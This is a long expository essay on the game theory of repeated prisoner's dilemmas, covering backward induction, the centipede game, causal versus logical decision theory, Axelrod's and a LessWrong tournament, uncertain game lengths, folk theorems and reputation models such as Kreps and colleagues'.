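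*On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998) uses payoffs like these in a game with three moves. Ann can stop at once, which gives her 2 and Bob 1. If she passes, Bob can stop, which gives her 1 and him 4. If Bob passes too, Ann can stop, which gives her 4 and Bob 3, or pass again, which gives her 3 and Bob 6. Passing resembles cooperating, since two passes leave both players better off than if Ann had stopped at once. But Ann would stop at her second turn, because 4 is more than 3. Bob would therefore get 3 by passing and 4 by stopping, so he would stop at his turn. That means Ann would get 1 by passing and 2 by stopping, so she stops immediately.

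The 1995 theorem depends on what Aumann calls substantive rationality. It must be common knowledge that each player would choose rationally at each of their turns, even a turn they know will never come. The argument depends on what Bob would choose, even though Ann's first move keeps him from choosing.

Ken Binmore argues in *Rationality and Backward Induction* that this assumption leaves out what most needs explaining. Ann doesn't pass because of what she estimates would happen if she did. But passing would be irrational, and Bob would be foolish to ignore that evidence. A useful model of a player must therefore include irrational as well as rational behaviour. Aumann insists that his theorem does not cover what players would do at positions off the predicted path. Binmore replies that, in that case, the theorem can't explain why staying on the path is rational.

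Binmore's example is an equilibrium of the three-move game in which Ann stops at once and Bob plans to pass with probability 1/3. With Aumann's payoffs, passing would give Ann 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2, the same as stopping. Bob loses nothing by this plan, because he never has to carry it out. Binmore argues that common knowledge of rationality doesn't exclude this equilibrium, and that it would be just as rational for Ann to pass. He also rejects the idea that what happens changes sharply when players fall slightly short of perfect common knowledge.

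*A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) describes a model by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker in which players have common knowledge of rationality but do not follow the backward-induction path. Asheim (1999) notes that the economist Elchanan Ben-Porath also reached the opposite conclusion to Aumann's.

Aumann's and Stalnaker's proofs are both correct. *Substantive rationality and backward induction* (Halpern, 2016) traces their disagreement to how they read the sentence "if the player were to reach this position, the player would be rational there". Halpern's model includes a rule that specifies, for each position, what would be true if the players reached it. The rule can keep Bob's view of Ann the same after she passes as it was before the game, which suits Aumann's argument, or it can let Bob revise his view, as Stalnaker does. The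 second reading seems more natural for people, and probably for paperclip machines, because someone who has just watched a player do something unexpected should at least consider that the player will do it again.

### Plans and actual play

The dispute is mainly about whether you should plan to defect after every possible history. Subgame-perfect equilibrium, which the economist Reinhard Selten defined and defended in 1975, requires the players' strategies to be best replies to each other from every position in the game, including positions they will never reach. Always defecting is the only strategy that meets this requirement in the 100-round game.

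A Nash equilibrium requires less, because the strategies only have to be best replies to each other as the game actually goes. Suppose you defect unless the other player cooperates in round 15, in which case you cooperate for a while. Against someone who always defects, this earns you exactly as much as always defecting, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. There are many others like it, but in every one both players defect in all 100 rounds.

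You can see why without working back from the end. Suppose two strategies lead to some cooperation, and consider the last round in which either player cooperates. After that, both defect and get 1 a round. A player who cooperated in that round could have defected then and in every later round, which would have earned them 1 more at once. This might have provoked the other player, but the worst anyone can do to a player who always defects is to defect too, which the other player was going to do anyway. So the cooperating player's strategy was not a best reply, and the strategies were not an equilibrium. This argument doesn't require anyone to stay rational after a surprise. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the result holds even for correlated equilibria, where players may follow private advice from a shared source.

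Aumann used similar reasoning in 1998 to avoid the dispute over surprising moves. Suppose it is common knowledge at the start of the centipede that players choose rationally at the turns they reach, with no assumption about the turns they don't reach. If the last turn they could reach under this assumption came after Ann's opening move, whoever moved just before it would know that the other player would stop there, and would do better to stop first. So the last reachable turn is Ann's opening move, and she stops at once. The same reasoning appears to work for the 100 rounds, if we replace the last reachable turn with the last round in which anyone cooperates.

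The critics therefore have a stronger case about what players should plan to do after earlier cooperation than about what they will actually do. They have good reasons to deny that a rational player must expect defection from someone who has cooperated 98 times. But if it is common knowledge at the start that both players are causal reasoners who will choose rationally whenever they move, neither will cooperate even once.

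Real players may lack that knowledge, and an equilibrium also requires them to be right about each other's strategies. Suppose you and another player each believe, wrongly, that the other is committed to tit for tat. You will both cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, scoring 199 points each. You are both making the best choice given your beliefs, and you won't discover your mistake until the game is over.

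### The charge of fragility

Yudkowsky's most obvious objection is that by defecting throughout, humanity loses 100 million lives it could have saved with a partner who also wanted to cooperate. An "irrational" player who sticks to tit for tat against an opponent who defects only in round 100 finishes with 198, which is less than the opponent's 201 but nearly twice what each of two "rational" players gets. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked whether it makes sense to say you are exploiting someone who ends up better off for it.

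One commenter answered that the harm comes from being known to be rational, not from being rational. Another replied that if you can change what others know about you only by ceasing to be rational, and doing so would benefit you, then remaining rational harms you. This is the same disagreement as the one over good acts and good characters in the twin dilemma.

It also seems strange that so much depends on the last round, where the two moves differ by only 1 point. Several commenters thought the result was an artefact of stating the number of rounds exactly. One argued that the longer the game, the less irrationality it takes to escape the conclusion. Others were reminded of the puzzle of a prisoner who is told he will be executed next week on a day he doesn't expect. He rules out the last day, then the day before it, and so on through the whole week, and is then surprised to be executed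 on Wednesday. The reasoning looks similar, but the prisoner turns out to be wrong, whereas two players who expect 100 rounds of defection and defect in all of them have predicted the game correctly.

Yudkowsky was most interested in what he saw as an inconsistency, that many people accept that rational players defect in a single round but look for excuses when the same kind of reasoning implies defecting a hundred times. A commenter saw no inconsistency, because defecting once is rational as long as your choice isn't evidence about the other player's, while the 100-round argument also requires common knowledge of rationality, which a single act of cooperation would destroy. The commenter seems right, since you can accept a dominance argument without assuming 99 layers of knowledge about another mind.

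Yudkowsky had anticipated something like this reply, and asked what happens if neither player sees a realistic chance that the other is stupid, for instance because both are superintelligences. Someone who accepts CDT and grants full common knowledge must accept the 100 defections or give up one of the assumptions, because the argument about the last act of cooperation applies.

Some commenters thought he was attacking a position that few people held. One recalled a professor teaching, almost 20 years earlier, that tit for tat can be worth the risk even when you know exactly when the game will end, provided there is some chance that the other player will try to cooperate. Another replied that people did hold the position he was attacking, and cited the first chapter of one of Binmore's textbooks.

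Perhaps the most useful reply came from a commenter who asked why anyone needs game theory as well as decision theory. If you have probabilities for how the other player thinks, you can use decision theory to choose your move, so a game theory amounts to a claim about those probabilities. A theory that treats how everyone thinks as certain must be wrong. This is harmless only when small errors make little difference, but in the 100-round game they make a very large difference. A causal reasoner who accepts this argument will start by assigning probabilities to different kinds of opponent, and even a small doubt about the other player can be enough to support cooperation for most of the game.

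### What LDT recommends over 100 rounds

Paul Gowder gave Yudkowsky a reading list on the subject that included Aumann, Bicchieri, Binmore, Reny, and Pettit and Sugden. Yudkowsky replied that he had already settled his position. He would cooperate with the machine if he thought it would take only one box in a Newcomb's problem where he was the predictor. He would apply this rule in every round, but might switch to tit for tat if the machine did not behave as he expected.

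In Arbital's formula for LDT, an agent chooses a whole policy, which here means a move for every possible history of play. The best policy depends on how the other player's moves are connected with the agent's.

If you play against an exact copy of yourself and neither of you randomizes, you will both make the same move in round 1, so your histories will match and you will make the same move in every later round. Cooperating throughout earns you 200. Defecting only in round 100 earns you 199, because your copy defects then too. LDT therefore recommends cooperating in every round. Backward induction fails at its first step, which is defection in the last round, because LDT recommends cooperating with a copy even in a single round. Two copies that follow CDT with full common knowledge get 100 each.

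If the other player ignores your moves, does not run your decision procedure and has not tried to predict you, cooperating loses you 1 point per round and gains you nothing. Under LDT, as under CDT, you defect in all 100 rounds and finish with 100 more points than if you had cooperated throughout.

Against a simple tit-for-tat player, the two theories also agree. You cooperate for 99 rounds, defect in round 100 and get 201.

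The theories again recommend different actions if the other player can predict your policy. For example, the opponent might play tit for tat only if they foresee that you will cooperate in round 100 as well, and otherwise always defect. If you follow LDT, you cooperate to the end and get 200. If you follow CDT, you will want to defect once you reach round 100, because the opponent has already made the prediction. The opponent foresees this and defects from the start, so you get at most 100.

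This makes the last round difficult for an LDT follower who isn't sure what kind of player they are facing. Cooperating in round 100 gains them 1 if the other player is a copy, and defecting gains them 1 if the other player plays tit for tat. They should therefore cooperate only if they think a copy is the more likely of the two. Ninety-nine rounds of mutual cooperation don't help them decide, because a copy and a tit-for-tat player would have made exactly the same moves.

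The paperclip machine is an even harder case, because humanity doesn't know whether the machine reasons similarly to humans. According to Arbital, nobody has yet formally analysed the prisoner's dilemma in LDT for players with only probabilistic beliefs about each other, so LDT has no proven answer for two strangers who only suspect they think alike.

### A tournament with 100 known rounds

A member of LessWrong later invited readers to submit strategies for a tournament in which every match lasted exactly 100 rounds. Readers submitted 25 entries, which contained 21 distinct strategies, and the organizer added one that moved at random. Each strategy played every other once. The payoffs were 7 for defecting against a cooperator, 4 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector.

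Four people independently submitted the strategy of always defecting, which follows from backward induction. It never lost a match but finished near the bottom of the table, below the random strategy. It won its matches with low scores, while variants of tit for tat scored more than twice as many points overall by cooperating with each other. But strategies that cooperated to the end also did fairly badly, and every strategy in the top five sometimes defected first.

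The winner played a version of tit for tat and then defected in rounds 99 and 100. The runner-up defected only in round 100. A strategy called Second Chance, which came third, defected in the last three rounds.

The organizer also ran an evolutionary version, in which strategies that scored well became more common. It began with 90 copies of each strategy, and the original winner led after 100 generations. In a longer run that included entries from readers of the organizer's blog, only three strategies were left by generation 600: the original winner, a blog reader's entry that also defected in the last two rounds, and Second Chance. By generation 1,000, Second Chance had 1,374 copies and the other two had 625 between them.

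The scores explain why Second Chance took over. Each row shows what a strategy earned in a match against the strategy at the top of the column:

| | Against the original winner | Against Second Chance |
|---|---|---|
| **Original winner** | 394 | 390 |
| **Second Chance** | 397 | 391 |

Second Chance does better than the original winner against either opponent, so it spreads. Once it has completely replaced the original winner, everyone gets 391 instead of 394. The tournament reproduced one step of the unravelling. A strategy that started defecting in round 97 would have had the same kind of advantage over Second Chance, because it would have scored 394 against Second Chance, which scores only 391 against itself. The process stopped there because nobody had entered a strategy that otherwise cooperated but began its final defections that early.

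The results are weak evidence about rational play in general, because the field was small, the rankings changed when the organizer added new strategies, and at least one entrant openly cared more about punishing defectors than about winning. Still, the entrants knew the number of rounds but not each other's strategies. Under those conditions the best course was to cooperate for about 98 rounds, and a causal reasoner with a sensible guess about the other entries could have chosen to do so.

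## Repeated play with an uncertain end

Backward induction needs a last round, after which nobody can respond. Suppose instead that each round is followed by another with a fixed probability δ, the continuation probability, which both players know. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, δ can also be read as a discount, so that a point in the next round is worth only δ points now, and the mathematics hardly changes. If δ is zero, the game is the one-shot game.

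### How much future is enough

Suppose the other player uses grim trigger, which means cooperating until you defect once and then defecting for ever. If you defect now, you may as well keep defecting, because the other player will defect whatever you do. With the standard payoffs, your two plans have these expected totals:

- Cooperate throughout: 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)
- Defect from now on: 3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

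Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ leaves 2 for cooperating and 3 − 2δ for defecting. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. With other payoffs, you compare R with (1 − δ)T + δP, and the condition becomes:

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Defecting gains you 1 now and loses you 1 in every later round. When δ is 1/2, there is one later round on average, so the gain equals the expected loss. Since δ never changes, the comparison is the same in round 500 as in round 1, and you gain nothing by delaying defection.

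If both players use grim trigger and δ is at least 1/2, neither can do better by switching strategies, so they are in a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is also subgame-perfect because both players would carry out the threat to defect. After a defection, each expects the other to defect forever, and the best reply to that is to defect.

This is ordinary causal reasoning, because your cooperation today causes the other player to cooperate tomorrow, even if the two of you don't think alike. The formula still gives the same thresholds as one from the one-shot game, where a follower of LDT cooperates if the probability q that the other player runs the same decision procedure is above 1/2, or above 0.1 percent with the twin dilemma's dollar amounts. For a causal reasoner to cooperate in the repeated game, δ has to be at least 1/2 or 0.1 percent, respectively. In both games you give up T − R for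 a chance of getting R instead of P. Under LDT that chance is the probability that the other player's choice follows yours, and in the repeated game it is the probability of a next round.

A causal reasoner also has to predict what the other player will do. You should defect against someone who always defects, however large δ is. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) removed this uncertainty by having people play against robots that they knew used grim trigger, so δ determined whether cooperating was worthwhile. People cooperated more in the first round when δ was higher, though overall they cooperated more than the theory predicted.

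### An average of 100 rounds and exactly 100

When δ is 0.99, the game lasts 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 rounds on average. The table compares this game with one that both players know will last exactly 100 rounds.

| | Exactly 100 rounds | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 100 | 100 |
| Later rounds you expect in round 1 | 99 | 99 |
| Later rounds you expect in round 99 | 1 | 99 |
| Later rounds you expect in round 100 | 0 | 99 |
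| Most cooperation possible in equilibrium | None | Every round |
| Highest total each player can expect if treated equally | 100 | 200 |

The open-ended game is usually shorter than the fixed one. Half of open-ended games end within 69 rounds, and 63 percent end before round 100. Players can sustain cooperation even when δ is 1/2 and they expect only two rounds in total, but they can't in a game with a million rounds and a known end. In the open-ended game, a player who defects against grim trigger in round 1 expects 3 + 99 = 102 points instead of 200, and the expected loss from first defecting in any later round is the same. In the fixed game, the number of remaining rounds falls by one each round until none are left.

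Much of the criticism that cooperation between causal reasoners is fragile rests on this comparison. The two games have the same payoffs and average length, but players expect 100 points instead of 200 when they know which round is the last. A causal theorist can reply that the games differ in round 100, where a player who defects loses no later payoffs in one game and an expected 99 points in the other. That seems right about round 100. It's harder to accept that this difference should also prevent cooperation in round 1, which it does only if the players have the many layers of knowledge about each other that backward induction requires.

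### How Axelrod ended his tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments for computer programs and changed how the games ended in the second. Hofstadter's (1983) *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* describes the first, which had 14 entries from game theorists and a program that moved at random. Each program played 200 moves against every other program and against a copy of itself, and the entrants knew the length. Tit for tat, the shortest program, won.

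Hofstadter gives the example of trading with a dealer you have never met. Once a month, each of you leaves a bag of goods in a forest for the other to collect. After years of honest trade, you secretly learn that the dealer is ill and will probably die within a month or two. If you care only about yourself, the surer you are that the next exchange is the last, the more reason you have to leave an empty bag.

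Axelrod wanted to reduce such effects in the second tournament, which had 62 entries plus the random program. He announced that each move would have a 0.00346 chance of being the last, a figure he chose so that half of all games would end within 200 moves. With his payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the grim-trigger threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2, far below the continuation probability of 0.99654.

Axelrod did not actually let chance end each game as it was being played. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, explain that he drew five lengths beforehand and used the same five for every pair of programs. His report lists only four of them: 63, 77, 151 and 308. Knight and colleagues work out from the reported average of 151 that the fifth must have been 156. (The announced rule implies an average of about 289, because a few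 games would be very long.)

It doesn't matter for the theory that the match lengths were already settled, because the programs didn't know them. In the surviving code, each program receives the current move number, both scores and the previous moves, but nothing about when the match will end. No program could therefore identify the last move and defect on it.

Tit for tat won again, so it had now won with both a known and an uncertain ending. Knowing the length of the first tournament's games gave little advantage against tit for tat. A program that copied it but defected on move 200, the last move, would have scored 602 instead of 600.

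Tit for tat's second victory was less secure than its fame suggests. When Knight and colleagues ran the tournament 25,000 times with the original programs, tit for tat won about 63 percent of the time, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won about 31 percent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tit for tat came 14th out of 50 in a similar tournament held about twenty years after Axelrod's book. An uncertain ending removes one reason to defect, but which strategy does best still depends on the other entrants.

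### A limit that both players know

Uncertainty about which round will be the last is not enough by itself to sustain cooperation. If δ is still 0.99 but the game must stop after round 1,000, only about one game in 23,000 gets that far. Players who reached round 1,000 would know it was the last, and both would defect. Backward induction then runs back from there to round 1, so if the limit is common knowledge, both players always defect.

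Gregory Kavka seems to have been the first to notice this, in 1983, and John Carroll gave the argument a more mathematical form in *Indefinite terminating points and the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (1987). The argument appears to apply to almost everything people do repeatedly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopkeeper, Jones, and a customer, Smith. Jones can't make more than one sale a second and won't live for a thousand years, so both know they will do business fewer than a trillion times. Carroll's argument implies that, given this limit, they should cheat each other today.

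Becker and Cudd (1990), in *Indefinitely repeated games*, replied that Carroll's conclusion depends on treating a game of indefinite length as a finite game whose length the players don't know, which reduces to an ordinary finite game. If any round might be followed by another, there is no last possible round from which to reason backward. Carroll later published a reply.

Neither model describes Smith and Jones well. In the standard theory, the players know from the start the probability that each round will be followed by another. If that probability ever falls to zero, they know when, so Smith and Jones could name the last possible sale, perhaps at noon on 10 June 2030. If it never falls to zero, they must believe that they might still be doing business in a thousand years. Real shopkeepers and customers know that their dealings will end, but they can't say which sale will be the last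 one possible.

Becker and Cudd also noticed that backward induction can start without any upper limit on the number of rounds, provided that δ falls far enough and stays low. Suppose δ is 0.99 after each of the first 99 rounds and 1/4 after every later round. The game could still go on for any number of rounds, but from round 100 onwards the expected number of further rounds is only 1/3. Each further round can bring you at most 2 points more than mutual defection would (3 instead of 1), so any future reward from the other player is worth at most 2/3 of a point in expectation. Defecting now gains you 1 point. Both players therefore defect from round 100 onwards, and backward induction then implies that they defect in every earlier round too.

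Even in a game that could go on forever, cooperation breaks down if both players can identify a point after which the future is worth too little, and each knows that the other has identified it. The Encyclopedia presents this as a reason to doubt the argument's assumptions, since Smith and Jones would each have to calculate the day when cheating becomes advantageous and expect the other to have done the same.

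The incentive that starts the induction can also be tiny. In the game that stops at round 1,000, someone who plays grim trigger against grim trigger and ignores the limit loses 1 point in one game in 23,000, or about 0.00004 points on average. If both players ignore the limit, each can expect almost 200 points. The result that all cooperation is impossible holds for players who would take any gain, however small, and who know this about each other.

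### Lengths that are almost common knowledge

Two people might both have a very good idea of when their dealings will end without having common knowledge of it. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games*, proved that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the game's length is enough to make cooperation possible. The result covers subgame-perfect equilibria, whereas an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, covered only Nash equilibria.

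The departure is small in three ways, according to the abstract of *Cooperation in repeated games*. The players are always right about the length to within K rounds (one round in the earlier version). With probability 1 − ε, they know it exactly, and in a game of T rounds they share this knowledge to a depth of εT layers. The length also differs from its average by only an exponentially small amount. If ε is 5 percent and the game has 1,000 rounds, there is a 95 percent chance that both players know the exact length, that each knows that the other knows, and so on for about 50 layers, whereas backward induction would need nearly 1,000.

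A simpler example shows how a little private uncertainty can be enough. Ann and Bob play for the twin dilemma's dollar amounts, and each possible length of the game is half as likely as the one before it. Ann learns only which of the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on contains the length. Bob learns whether the length is 1 and, if not, which of the pairs 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and so on contains it. Both therefore know the length to within one round. Each agrees to cooperate until sure that the current round is the last, and to defect in every later round if the other defects before that.

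Suppose the true length is 4. Ann knows it is 3 or 4, so when round 4 begins she knows it is the last round, and she defects. Bob knows only that it is 4 or 5, and he thinks there is one chance in three of a fifth round. His choice in round 4 has these consequences:

- If there is no fifth round, Ann is defecting now, and cooperating costs Bob $1,000.
- If there is a fifth round, Ann must have learned that the length is 5 or 6, so she is still cooperating. If Bob cooperates too, he gets $1,000,000 now and can then defect against her for $1,001,000. If he defects now, he gets $1,001,000 and then only $1,000. Cooperating gains him $999,000.

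Bob's expected gain from cooperating is about $332,000, so he cooperates even though the game turns out to be over. Ann faced the same choice in round 3 and cooperated for the same reason. They therefore both cooperate in every round except the last. If someone had announced the length publicly, Ann and Bob would both have defected throughout.

This scheme doesn't work with the standard payoffs. Each player would have to think the longer of their two possible lengths at least as likely as the shorter. If that were true of every pair, the probabilities would add up to more than 1. Neyman's theorem guarantees that some other arrangements do work.

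Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, reaches a similar result for players who each privately know a deadline by which the game must end. Her main example is a partnership that will dissolve. Cooperation can survive even when the deadlines are so strongly correlated that the players come arbitrarily close to common knowledge of the ending. Carroll's argument therefore requires players to know each other's limits, and to know that they know them, in addition to each having a limit in mind.

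These results weaken the charge of fragility in one respect, because causal reasoners can cooperate even when they know almost exactly when the game will end. Ordinary uncertainty about the ending is therefore no great threat to their cooperation. But the results also strengthen the charge, because a difference in knowledge that the players might never notice can completely change the theory's prediction.

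### Many equilibria

When the future matters enough, cooperation is only one of many possible equilibrium outcomes. Results called folk theorems show that players can sustain any average payoffs the game makes available, as long as each player gets more than they could secure alone. With the standard payoffs, any available pair of average payoffs that gives both players more than 1 a round is an equilibrium outcome once δ is high enough. The players agree on a pattern of moves and defect for ever if anyone departs from it. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, describe the set of possible outcomes as essentially unrestricted.

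Always defecting is also an equilibrium for every value of δ. In other possible equilibria, the players take turns exploiting each other or cooperate only on every tenth round. Neyman's 1999 paper extends this variety of equilibria to finite games whose length is not quite common knowledge.

The theorem makes it hard to test the theory by watching people play. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen 1992) proved, using the prisoner's dilemma as an example, that subgame-perfect equilibrium places almost no restriction on what two players do over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. Suppose that δ is 0.99 and that Bob agrees to cooperate for 30 rounds while Ann defects, after which both will cooperate. If either breaks the agreement, both defect for ever. Bob can expect about 148 points if he keeps to it and only 100 if he refuses. An observer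 who saw only the first 30 rounds might think that Bob was irrational or that Ann was incapable of cooperating, although they are in a mostly cooperative equilibrium.

Tit for tat has no special standing among these equilibria. If both players use it and δ is at least 1/2, neither gains by switching. But as the Encyclopedia points out, it is not subgame-perfect in general. If one player defected once, the two would take turns defecting from then on. With the standard payoffs and δ above 1/2, the wronged player would do better to cooperate than to retaliate.

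### Who gets how much

Players who both want to avoid constant defection may still disagree about how to share the gains from cooperating. Arbital compares the open-ended dilemma to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. On the standard analysis, the second player should accept even an offer of $1.

In Arbital's example, an LDT player meets a causal reasoner, and both know which is which. The LDT player adopts a policy of cooperating in two rounds out of every three as long as the causal reasoner cooperates in all of them, and of defecting for ever after a single defection. These are the totals for three rounds:

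| | LDT player | Causal reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal reasoner accepts** | 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 |
| **Causal reasoner refuses** | 3 | 3 |
| **Both cooperate in every round** | 6 | 6 |

The causal reasoner can't change the policy and prefers 4 to 3, so they accept. These totals leave out the chance that the game stops. If the LDT player defects in every third round, that chance matters most in the second, when the causal reasoner could get 3 by defecting and would get nothing in the next round if they cooperated. Accepting is still best at that point only if δ is at least about 0.83. An equal division requires only 1/2, so an unfair arrangement needs a longer expected future to be stable.

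The LDT player's advantage comes mostly from being committed. A causal reasoner who could make a visible and binding commitment first might demand the same 7 points from someone else. A causal reasoner might also refuse at first if there were some chance the LDT player would give way, because refusing loses 1 point every three rounds and winning equal treatment would gain 2.

LDT's contribution is more distinctive when both players follow it but disagree about what is fair. Suppose you think you should get 7 points, and the other player thinks you should get 6. Arbital suggests that the other player accept your proposal with a probability of 74 percent and otherwise always defect. You can then expect 7 × 0.74 + 3 × 0.26 = 5.96 points, slightly less than the 6 you would get by proposing an equal division. The other player expects only 3.74 points instead of the 4 they would get by always accepting.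 They accept this loss because anyone who could predict that they would always accept would demand 7. Any acceptance rate below 75 percent would remove your reason to ask for more than 6.

The same idea applies to the ultimatum game, where Yudkowsky first suggested it informally. A player who thinks $5 is fair would accept $4 about 83 percent of the time, so someone who offered $4 to keep $6 would expect to get $4.98 on average. Small disagreements about what is fair then make rejection occasional instead of certain. A causal reasoner who has already received an offer and will never play again has no reason to refuse it, unless they committed beforehand to refusing.

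This rule doesn't tell the players what is fair. Arbital assumes that each already has a figure in mind, and concedes that it may be impossible to derive one from scratch. Nobody has proved that two LDT players would settle on the rule. If their figures differ, they also lose some of what they could have shared, because they sometimes end up defecting for ever (26 percent of the time in the example). Only exact copies avoid the problem, since LDT has them cooperate in every round here too, whatever the value of δ.

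LDT also lacks a satisfactory way of dealing with threats. Arbital adds a third option to the dilemma, "Nuke", which costs both players $100 if either chooses it. An LDT player who moves second can adopt the policy of defecting if the first player cooperates and choosing Nuke otherwise. A causal reasoner who foresees this will cooperate and be exploited. But a cleverer opponent can exploit the LDT player in the same way, by choosing Nuke unless it predicts that the LDT player will cooperate unconditionally. Under the LDT formula as written so far, the LDT player gives in, because unconditional cooperation has the best result of the available policies. Arbital argues that a rational player should accept mutually beneficial trades and ignore extortion, but describes proving such an equilibrium as an open problem. Without that proof, LDT has no general way to tell a demand for 7 points out of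 every three rounds from a fair offer backed by the same threat to defect for ever.

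## A known last round and a small doubt about the other player

Cooperation can also return when both players know which round is the last. Suppose there are N rounds and you aren't quite sure which strategy the other player follows. With probability q they play tit for tat, and otherwise they always defect. The table compares two plans.

| | Total against tit for tat | Total against constant defection | Expected total |
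|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | N + 2 | N | N + 2q |
| **Play tit for tat, but defect in the last round** | 2N + 1 | N − 1 | N − 1 + q(N + 2) |

The second expected total minus the first is qN − 1, so the second plan is better when q is greater than 1/N. Over 100 rounds, the two plans break even when q is 1 percent. Cooperating in round 1 loses you 1 point if the other player always defects, and leads to a gain of 99 points if they play tit for tat. In Yudkowsky's 100-round story, humanity would risk a million lives for a chance to save 99 million. With the twin dilemma's dollar amounts, a q of about 1 in 99,000 would be enough.

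This comparison of two plans holds the opponent's behaviour fixed, so it does not yet establish an equilibrium. A selfish opponent who knew about your doubt would do better to imitate tit for tat than to defect from the start, because you would keep cooperating with anyone who seemed to be playing it.

### Why a selfish player imitates tit for tat

Kreps, Milgrom and two co-authors (1982) turned this idea into an equilibrium result in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. In their main model, Bob thinks there is a small probability q that Ann can only play tit for tat. If she isn't limited in this way, she is as selfish and rational as he is. In equilibrium, each player's strategy must be the best available at every point, given beliefs that the player updates while watching the other play.

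Suppose Ann is in fact selfish, has played tit for tat so far, and n rounds remain. With the standard payoffs, and counting points above or below the 1 a round that both get from mutual defection, the argument goes like this:

1. If Ann departs from tit for tat, Bob knows that she is selfish. Backward induction then applies and both defect to the end. Departing therefore gains Ann at most 2 points (3 instead of 1, once).
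2. As long as she doesn't depart, Bob can cooperate until she first defects, and defect from then on. This gains him n points if she really plays tit for tat and loses him at most 1 if she doesn't, so he can expect at least qn − 1. If he has just defected, he has to win back her cooperation first, and can expect at least q(n − 1) − 2.
3. Bob does no worse if selfish Ann plays tit for tat to the end, and a tit-for-tat player always finishes within 3 points of the opponent. By imitating tit for tat, Ann can therefore expect at least q(n − 1) − 5.
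4. Cooperating now costs Ann at most 1 point, after which n − 1 rounds remain. She can expect at least q(n − 2) − 6 in total, which is more than 2 if n is greater than 8/q + 2.

So selfish Ann imitates tit for tat for certain until about 8/q rounds remain, however long the game is. Bob mostly cooperates too. While Ann is copying his moves, each defection loses him about 1 point by the time he has restored cooperation, so if he defected often, he would do better by cooperating until the final stretch. Kreps and colleagues conclude that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has a ceiling that does not depend on N. With the standard payoffs, their argument gives a ceiling of roughly 26/q, or about 2,600 rounds for a doubt of 1 percent.

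For 100 rounds and a doubt of 1 percent, 8/q + 2 is 802, which is more than the number of rounds, so the proof guarantees nothing. If the doubt is 10 percent, the proof guarantees only that Ann will imitate tit for tat for the first 18 rounds. Kreps and colleagues say their bounds are loose. In one example, Bob is almost certain that Ann plays tit for tat, and their formula allows for ten rounds of defection at the end, where they would expect one.

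Cooperation still breaks down before the end. Bob defects in round 100 whatever he believes about Ann, so a selfish Ann has nothing to gain by cooperating in round 99. By cooperating in round 99, Bob loses 1 point if Ann is selfish and gains 1 if she plays tit for tat, so he needs to think tit for tat is at least 50 percent likely. He started at 1 percent, and his estimate can rise only if a selfish Ann would sometimes have defected by then. Otherwise, he learns nothing from her cooperation. If a selfish Ann would have defected half the time in each round, every cooperative move would double the odds that she plays tit for tat, and seven such moves would raise Bob's estimate from 1 percent to just over 50. The actual equilibrium has more complicated probabilities, and Kreps and colleagues don't try to describe its last rounds in full.

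Bob and Ann can cooperate even if he has no doubt about her. Suppose he knows that she is selfish, but she isn't sure that he knows. She plays tit for tat, hoping to deceive him, and he acts as if she has succeeded, because he benefits too. Now suppose she knows that he knows, but he isn't sure that she does. She still plays tit for tat, hoping that he will act deceived, and he does so in case she believes the act. Kreps and colleagues show that any number of these layers can be added. If the game is long enough, the players cooperate until near the end unless it is common knowledge that Ann is not a tit-for-tat player.

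### Which doubt?

In an open-ended game, always defecting is an equilibrium no matter how patient the players are. The 1982 result is stronger, because a small chance that the other player is playing tit for tat rules out that equilibrium in a long enough game. But this depends on which strategy Bob suspects the other player might be using.

Suppose instead that Bob thinks Ann might cooperate unconditionally. That gives him no reason to cooperate, because such a player would cooperate whatever he did. A selfish Ann has no reason to imitate such a player either, since Bob would exploit her. The earlier argument about the last act of cooperation still applies, so both selfish players defect throughout, even if Bob thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Ann cooperates unconditionally.

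Kreps and colleagues also consider players who each think there is a small chance that the other enjoys mutual cooperation enough to prefer it to exploiting a cooperator. In some equilibria, they then cooperate until the last few rounds. But they may instead defect throughout, because a player who enjoys mutual cooperation will cooperate only if they expect the other to. If it is common knowledge that one player has ordinary selfish payoffs, both always defect.

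Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, turned this sensitivity into a general objection. They showed that by choosing what the players suspect, however small the probability, you can get almost any outcome that the folk theorems allow in an endless game. They pick a pattern of play and suppose that each player might be a "crazy" type who follows it until someone departs from it, and then defects for ever. Selfish players imitate the crazy types until near the end, for the same reason that Ann imitates tit for tat.

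If the pattern is constant cooperation, the crazy type plays grim trigger. By the argument, with the standard payoffs and a 1 percent chance on each side that the other player is the crazy type, both players cooperate for about the first 700 of 1,000 rounds. But the pattern could equally be that Bob always cooperates and Ann defects in every third round, which gives her an average payoff of 7/3 per round and him 4/3. Two selfish players could then follow this pattern for at least the first 9,000 of 10,000 rounds, because each thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the other is committed to it.

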